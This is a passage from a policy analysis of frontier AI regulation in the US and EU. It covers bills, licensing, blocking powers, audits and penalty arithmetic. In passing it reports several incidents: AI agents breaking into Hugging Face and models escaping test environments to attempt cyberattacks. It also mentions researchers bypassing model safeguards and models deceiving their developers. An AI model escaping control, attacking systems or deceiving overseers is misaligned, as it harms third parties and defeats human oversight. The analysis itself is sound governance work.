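California's legislature had tried a stronger approach in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling critical harms, including mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of those models.

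The bill would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut its model down completely. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. CSIS notes that the shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan leave it out.

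SB 1047 would have given courts some guidance on what reasonable care means. They would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. A company that avoided looking for dangers would therefore have had a weaker defence.

SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability under the bill. Courts could have made affiliated companies pay if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability. But only the state could have sued under the bill, so a victim would still have needed a claim under ordinary tort law, although evidence from a state case could have helped.

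Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for applying strict standards whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

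The objection about size does not explain why Newsom later signed SB 53, which relies on the same computing threshold. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to write an unnecessary report, whereas under SB 1047 it might have had to delay or redesign the model.

Senators returned to the idea of a duty of care in September 2026. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer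 was taking reasonable steps.

The Senate proposal would require a developer to justify its precautions while it could still change them, whereas in a negligence suit the victim has to prove carelessness after she is hurt. The developer's answers could later help victims, if courts let them see the documents.

However, a duty to take reasonable steps does not specify which steps are reasonable. A developer might decide that the $40 million precaution was unnecessary, and the commerce secretary would need an expert to show otherwise. As Kolstad and colleagues found for negligence, an unclear standard can lead companies to spend too little or too much on precautions.

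*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to set the standard in advance. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels and specify safeguards for each, much as the government does for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. This would also give courts a clearer basis for deciding liability. Its weakness is that biosafety officials have decades of experience with pathogens and containment, while AI researchers disagree about which safeguards will work on the next model.

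### Outside evaluation under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require outside checks of a developer's precautions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three levels of duties in the original text. A company at a higher level would also have to meet the duties of the lower levels.

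| Company | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum, but it has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
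| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. But a developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so it would have to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could seek up to $1 million per violation per day.

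A verifier could examine unredacted records at any time, which would partly make up for the shortage of independent experts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would revoke a verifier's license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable correction, and that the developer had failed to act.

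Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put problems in writing. A claimant who obtained such a report could use it to prove that the developer knew about a danger and ignored advice on how to reduce it. The public would see only a redacted version of the yearly audit, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive more.

Verifiers would accept a model's protection if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an easier standard to meet than it first appears. Suppose the model in the worked example brings $1 billion a year in benefits. It would pass even without the $40 million precaution, because the remaining expected harm is only $200 million. Skipping the precaution would still be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but a favourable report could help the developer persuade a jury that it had been careful.

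Developers would also choose and pay the people checking them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors in this way, and a 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they checked polluted less.

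The FRONTIER Act would bar developers and their compliance auditors from having financial interests in each other, and would require licensed verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. It would not assign them at random or pay them from a common fund. Measuring chimney smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developer, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client would have more opportunity to do so.

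Trahan released a revised version in November 2026 that leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of three serious bills on frontier AI, because it still has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The proposed SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft on December 2. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. States could still set stricter rules.

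Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government safety standards. Regulators could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities, or require a certain amount of human oversight in AI research.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could remove one of Hugging Face's main obstacles to suing OpenAI, which is having to prove knowledge or intent.

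The choice between private verifiers and government staff depends partly on who could do the work soon. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should test models first because an independent private market does not yet exist. Officials could transfer the work to approved private firms later. The government's testers would not depend on fees from developers, but it would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts as the companies.

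Neither approach works without reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposals for a federal law and warns that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that nobody has developed. Requiring an audit might encourage companies to develop those methods, but it might also produce reports that look rigorous and identify few dangers.

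Outside evaluation costs more than disclosure. A June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If five developers like the one in the worked example each accounted for a fifth of that budget, a rule requiring the $40 million precaution would cost $60 million a year per developer. The precaution would then need a 60% chance of working to justify the rule, compared with 50% under the $10 million authority assumed earlier.

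Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about 21 months, so a model released on the day the bill became law could be near retirement before evaluators had to test anything. Sponsors would also have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends.

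### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce their risks. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

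These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in other ways. CSIS notes that the Act does not require outside evaluation. The code generally does, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

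European rules cover more kinds of harm than the American ones, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A single death can count as a serious incident, and under the code, a developer that suspects its model led to someone's death has ten days to report it. A suicide like Adam Raine's could therefore require a report in Europe, but it would fall far below the catastrophic-risk thresholds in California and New York.

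Developers must also give technical information to businesses that build on their models. This could help a court divide the blame between the maker of a medical chatbot and the developer of the model behind it. Victims do not automatically receive these documents or the reports sent to regulators, but a claimant with a product liability case could ask a court to order their disclosure. Such a claim would still not cover purely financial losses.

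Europe's law also differs in the size of its fines. The table shows how much each penalty would matter to the developer that gains $10 million a year by skipping the precaution. It assumes that the law requires the precaution and that the authority detects every violation.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | Violations needed to cancel the $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
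| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 4 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, 30% for later ones | 1, if that computing power cost $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | $1 million per violation per day | 1 lasting 10 days |
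| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1 |

SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state could not have used them against a developer that skipped a required precaution if neither had resulted yet.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these laws cover developers based on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued against relying on this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They would identify the largest AI developers by company-wide measures, such as yearly spending on AI research, and regulate how those companies behave.

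Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A rule tied to one technical threshold may therefore miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one, and regulators would have to keep revising it. The FRONTIER Act's July text would make revision difficult because it would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

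Some dangers, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control during internal research, arise before the model is finished. The precautions against them include security, staff training and rules about who can approve an experiment. A regulator that examined models only at release could miss failures in all of these precautions.

Regulating companies rather than individual models would spare a university or small start-up whose model crossed a technical threshold. Large developers could also use one safety programme for many models instead of repeating the same paperwork for each. Records of the company's decisions may be more useful to a claimant than a report on the model, because negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

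The main objection is that a small company might build something dangerous. A start-up could copy a larger developer's methods cheaply, or a company could publish a powerful model for others to modify. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other rules may be needed for such cases. They argue that the largest developers will usually reach new capabilities first, so a regulator with limited staff should begin with them. This is less reassuring if a small competitor can reach the same capabilities a few months later with far weaker safeguards.

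Recent laws combine the two approaches. SB 53 first applies a computing threshold, then places extra duties on companies with high revenue. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal better, but a company must also meet the revenue test. A developer that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not have to hire an auditor or publish a safety framework.

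## Licences and the power to stop a release

A developer can comply fully with California's disclosure law and still release a dangerous model. Licensing would require developers to get official permission before a release, and a blocking power would let an authority or a judge stop a release that doesn't need permission. Both are harder to justify than a disclosure duty, because an official who overestimates the risk could keep a useful model from everyone who would have benefited.

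### Four forms of control

| Form | What the authority does | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Decides whether a company may train or run frontier models | The company may not start |
| Approval of each model | Decides whether a model is safe enough to release | The model stays unreleased |
| Access before release | Tests the model for a fixed period | The release goes ahead |
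| Emergency blocking power | Orders the developer to hold back or withdraw a model | The model stays available |

In the US, nuclear plant operators need a licence, and each new drug needs approval. The last column is especially important for AI because the evidence about a new model will often be unclear. When it is, a developer can't release the model under an approval rule, but can under an emergency power unless someone acts in time to stop it.

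A developer's licence can also set conditions on the company's internal practices, including computer security and risky experiments, and the authority can revoke the licence if the company breaks them.

### The argument for prior permission

Only an authority that could refuse permission would stop the developer with $3 billion from going ahead with a release that does more harm than good even with the precaution in place. A fine for skipping the precaution would not stop the release, because the developer could take the precaution and still go ahead. Damages would not stop it either, because the developer could not pay for most of the harm.

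Some releases are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a later order to withdraw the model achieves little.

Let *B* be the yearly benefit of a model, *H* the harm from an accident and *p* the yearly chance of one. An authority that compares only average harm and benefit should refuse permission when *pH* is greater than *B*, that is, when *p* is greater than *B*/*H*. For a model that brings $1 billion a year in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, the limit on *p* is 0.1%. If the worst accident would do $10 billion of harm, the limit is 10%, so the authority should allow the model in the worked example, which has a 2% risk. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for the disasters that developers could not pay for.

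### From the 2023 proposals to the June 2026 order

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements so that officials would know what companies were building. Enforcement might include licences to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. But they reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of the time.

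Governments adopted reporting requirements but not licensing. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

The US came closest to licensing a year later, through export law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends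 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and criticised the government for improvising it under laws not designed for AI and giving the company no due process.

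The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such policy reversals undermine AI safety and governance worldwide.

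The episode weakens one argument against a statute that lets officials block a release, namely that the government would leave developers alone without it. Officials who fear a model may still use whatever law is available to stop its release. A statute could at least require them to give reasons and let the company respond.

### Current American designs

Roll Call reports that a bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. A developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations could not deploy it without taking part in the programme, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke this rule. The bill would require developers to submit to the tests but not to pass them. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations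 are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given officials 45 days' access to a model before its release. Opponents blocked it the same month. Such access gives officials time to find a danger, but they still need the legal power to act on it.

Stan reports that the Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar covered a government power to block certain models it judged unsafe. The company could then have challenged the decision in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also have sent government auditors to test products. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29. Trump had already said that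 existing powers were enough.

In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) offered legislators several options. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic listed requiring the agency to go through a court as one possible check on this power.

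Under the draft bill that leaked in October, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend a model (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

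| Design | Trigger | Burden | Decision-maker | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Anthropic had to obtain a licence | Commerce Department | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Developer must cooperate with tests | Energy Department runs the tests | None for each model |
| Senate talks | Government judges an advanced model unsafe | Company would have to challenge a block | Government first, then a court; details unsettled | Unsettled |
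| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Government must prove its case | Federal judge | Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |

Critics of Anthropic's draft focus on the burden of proof. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

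The word "imminent" could be an even greater obstacle. Suppose a model that provides $1 billion a year in benefits has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster within a year. The expected harm is $50 billion, 50 times the benefit, but a judge might not call the disaster imminent at those odds.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse and compared the power to emergency orders against workplace and chemical hazards. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and said the draft would leave export controls in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that for AI the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. Workplace safety law already comes close, because a judge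 can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

The two sides could compromise on a short block that expires unless a judge confirms it, an option Anthropic's June framework includes for imminent catastrophic risks. Mistakenly blocking a model worth $1 billion a year for 14 days would cost about $38 million in lost benefits. Leaving a 5% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster in place for the same two weeks would have an expected cost of nearly $2 billion, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year.

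### Drug approval

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That rule allowed Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to hold up approval of thalidomide in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the US. In 1962 Congress tightened the law by also requiring evidence that new drugs worked.

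The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half, while the share of ineffective ones hardly changed. Peltzman estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drugs. Innovation also slowed in Britain, though by less, so the law probably explains only part of the decline.

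In 1992 drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis.

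These results favour an approval authority with plenty of staff over one with only a strict deadline. A 45-day limit on AI reviews would achieve little if the government had too few people to test a model in that time.

The FDA can ask for a trial that compares how many patients recover with and without a drug. An AI authority would have no similar trial to measure a 0.1% chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Users can also give a model new tools and instructions after it is approved, whereas a drug stays the same.

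### Nuclear power

Critics of licensing often cite American nuclear power. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, its first construction approval since 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission had ordered changes to reactors that were already half-built, and owners had to redo finished work. Coal largely supplied the electricity that the missing reactors would have generated, and its air pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels, which suggests that blocking a reactor can cause more deaths than it prevents.

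However, the decline also had causes other than licensing. American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have prompted some of that supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase.

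Vogtle also had serious problems after it was licensed. The licence review took about four years, but the reactors did not enter service until 2023 and 2024, and the project cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. South Korea licenses its reactors too, but its construction costs stayed stable or fell for decades.

Nuclear power is therefore better evidence against changing the rules during construction than against licensing. This should worry AI developers, because a safety standard for frontier models would have to change often. An authority could limit the disruption by fixing the standard when a training run begins and applying later changes only in emergencies. In 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That is a sensible limit for a plant that may run for 60 years, but many AI models would be out of date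 before such a review ended.

### Unreliable tests and narrow thresholds

There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, as the dispute over Fable 5 shows. The government believed there was a way around the safeguards of a model that could write attack software. Anthropic considered it a narrow trick that revealed only capabilities other available models also had, and argued that recalling a product over such a minor finding would stop frontier releases across the industry (Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*).

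An unreliable test can still be worth using if the harm is large enough. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the authority would block 9 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones. If each block lasts three months, long enough to fix any real fault, and each model brings $1 billion a year in benefits, the blocks cost $27 billion in lost benefits. They are worthwhile only if the 9 dangerous models would have done more than $3 billion of harm each, on average.

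This is the main argument for narrow thresholds. A test this poor would not justify blocking models to prevent $1 billion accidents, the minimum for property damage in Anthropic's draft, but it would easily justify blocking them to prevent $100 billion accidents. An authority can also refuse permission without estimating the risk, for example because the developer skipped a required test or kept information from its evaluator. Anthropic's June framework includes several such grounds for refusal. They are easy to prove, but a developer could avoid all of them and still release a dangerous model.

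American courts might object to licensing even with a good test, because they rarely allow the government to stop speech before it happens (prior restraint). *RTFB*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a comment in which Will Duffield of the Cato Institute made this objection to an earlier model bill. The objection depends on whether a model or its output counts as speech, which *Garcia* left open.

### Delay and competition

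A 45-day wait for a model worth $1 billion a year costs society about $123 million in benefits. In the worked example, it also avoids about $25 million of expected harm. Suppose officials used the time to make the developer adopt the $40 million precaution, which leaves society $60 million a year better off. The model would then have to stay in use for about 20 months to make up for the delay, almost as long as GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT. The review would be much easier to justify for a model that might cause a catastrophe. Officials could shorten the wait by testing the model while the developer runs its own tests.

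Unpredictable rules can cause further delay. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who work for free-market think tanks, warned after the June order that unexplained interventions would make companies "slow-walk new models" (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*). Delay can also reduce safety, because the people who defend computer networks need the new models. The Commerce Department's exemption for trusted partners suggests that defenders could get a model while officials decide whether to allow a general release.

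Requiring approval may also protect the largest companies from competition, since a start-up has less money for lawyers and may not survive a long review. Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulation for this reason. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups, because it covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Narrow thresholds like these reduce the burden on small competitors but might miss a dangerous model.

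### Models used before release

A licence that applied only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several incidents in 2026 in which unreleased models escaped from test environments inside frontier companies and attempted cyberattacks. A release licence could increase this risk if a company that expected to be refused kept its most dangerous model for its own research.

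Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told senators that evaluators should work inside companies during development and internal use, according to Roll Call. The coalition whose letter Americans for Responsible Innovation published also wants models examined more before companies use them internally. The SAFE AI Act would apply its government tests before internal use.

Approving each internal use would be impractical, since researchers may run many versions of a model in a day. Licensing the developer would work better, because the authority could set standing conditions, such as keeping test agents off the internet, and inspect the company for compliance. The company might then need permission at only a few points, such as before a very large training run or before letting a new model do research with little supervision. The authority would have to decide on a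 training run before anyone knew what the model could do, so it would be judging the company's precautions rather than the model.

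## Whether a regulator would enforce better than courts do

Licence conditions and testing duties protect people only if officials enforce them. Critics of special AI laws argue that officials would do no better than courts, because the obstacles that stop courts from making developers pay damages would also stop officials from fining them. If the evidence of carelessness is in a company's private files, an inspector may have as much trouble finding it as a victim's lawyer would.

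### Obstacles that only lawsuits face

A regulator can enforce a safety rule without waiting for victims to trace harm or make claims. A developer that skips a required test breaks the rule even if its model never hurts anyone, and the regulator need not prove that the test would have prevented an injury. The regulator can also spread the cost of an investigation over everyone at risk, whereas a fraud victim's lawyer has to recover that cost from a single award.

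California's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much easier it is to act without an injured claimant. The state announced an investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November.

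However, California's suit against OpenAI relies on a general statute, the Unfair Competition Law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. A legislature therefore doesn't need an AI statute just to let the state sue when nobody else does, but it does need one to specify precautions in advance or to let inspectors into a company before anything goes wrong.

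### Obstacles that regulators share

Secrecy hampers officials as well as victims. The Attorney General complained about redacted answers, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access but limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

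Employees could reveal what a company leaves out, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the protection for those who do, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who noticed agents escaping might not be covered.

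Expertise is scarce for both courts and regulators. A regulator can use one team for many investigations, but it may struggle to keep that team. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), has since joined California's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI.

Political pressure probably affects a regulator more than a court, because legislators set a regulator's powers and budget. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the risks "hypothetical". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 later lost some of its safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. Companies also lobby for limits on liability, but a federal judge with life tenure is harder for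 them to influence than an agency that needs money every year.

### The record of AI-specific laws

By early December 2026, there were no reported penalties under the main laws on frontier models. Most of these laws had been in force too briefly for that to be much evidence of weak enforcement.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Reported penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
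| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | None possible yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | None |

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53. According to Mission Local, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies only one ground that might have applied, the one for models that deceive their developers. That ground requires that the deception occur outside a test designed to provoke it and that the incident show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The second condition is doubtful here because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

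This was a gap in the law rather than a failure to enforce it. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident, so their laws have the same gap. The definition is also awkward to apply, because officials may have to investigate an incident before they can tell whether the developer had to report it. Even when developers must report, they have to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

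Developers send these reports to the state's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, along with summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The state has not published the number of incidents reported. Its first anonymised annual report is due from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened or that companies were not reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

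In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely under SB 53 because the law, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, sets no particular standards for what a framework must contain.

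The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. Its experience with social media suggests that fines will be slow. It opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. That was faster than the American states, which took nearly five years to reach a settlement with Meta, but both cases lasted longer than GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT.

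Regulators' staffing is modest. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many worked on research funding and other tasks unrelated to frontier safety. California's Attorney General was still building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). New York's law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

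Developers can also challenge a law written for AI before anyone enforces it. In 2024, Colorado passed an AI Act to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. The company had already sued over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

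### How large a penalty has to be

The developer that pays for 30% of the harm gains $10 million a year by skipping its precaution. A fine deters it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds that gain. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $40 million.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps fines under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. At the same chance of detection, one maximum fine would cost the developer $250,000 on average, so the state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations to make the precaution worth buying.

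More generally, let *s* be the share of harm the developer pays for and *d* the chance of detection. The precaution saves it $100 million × *s* in damages, so the fine, in millions of dollars, has to exceed (40 − 100*s*)/*d*.

| Share of harm paid | Fine needed if detection is certain | At 50% detection | At 25% detection | At 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million | $80 million | $160 million | $400 million |
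| 10% | $30 million | $60 million | $120 million | $300 million |
| 30% | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| 40% | None | None | None | None |

Better liability law therefore makes the regulator's job easier. With a 25% chance of detection, raising the developer's share from 10% to 30% cuts the necessary fine by two thirds.

These fines are small compared with the damages that would have the same effect. If the developer pays after three in ten accidents, courts would have to add about $3.3 billion to the award for a $10 billion accident. The fines can be smaller because an authority can punish the omission in any year, while the precaution prevents an accident only about once a century.

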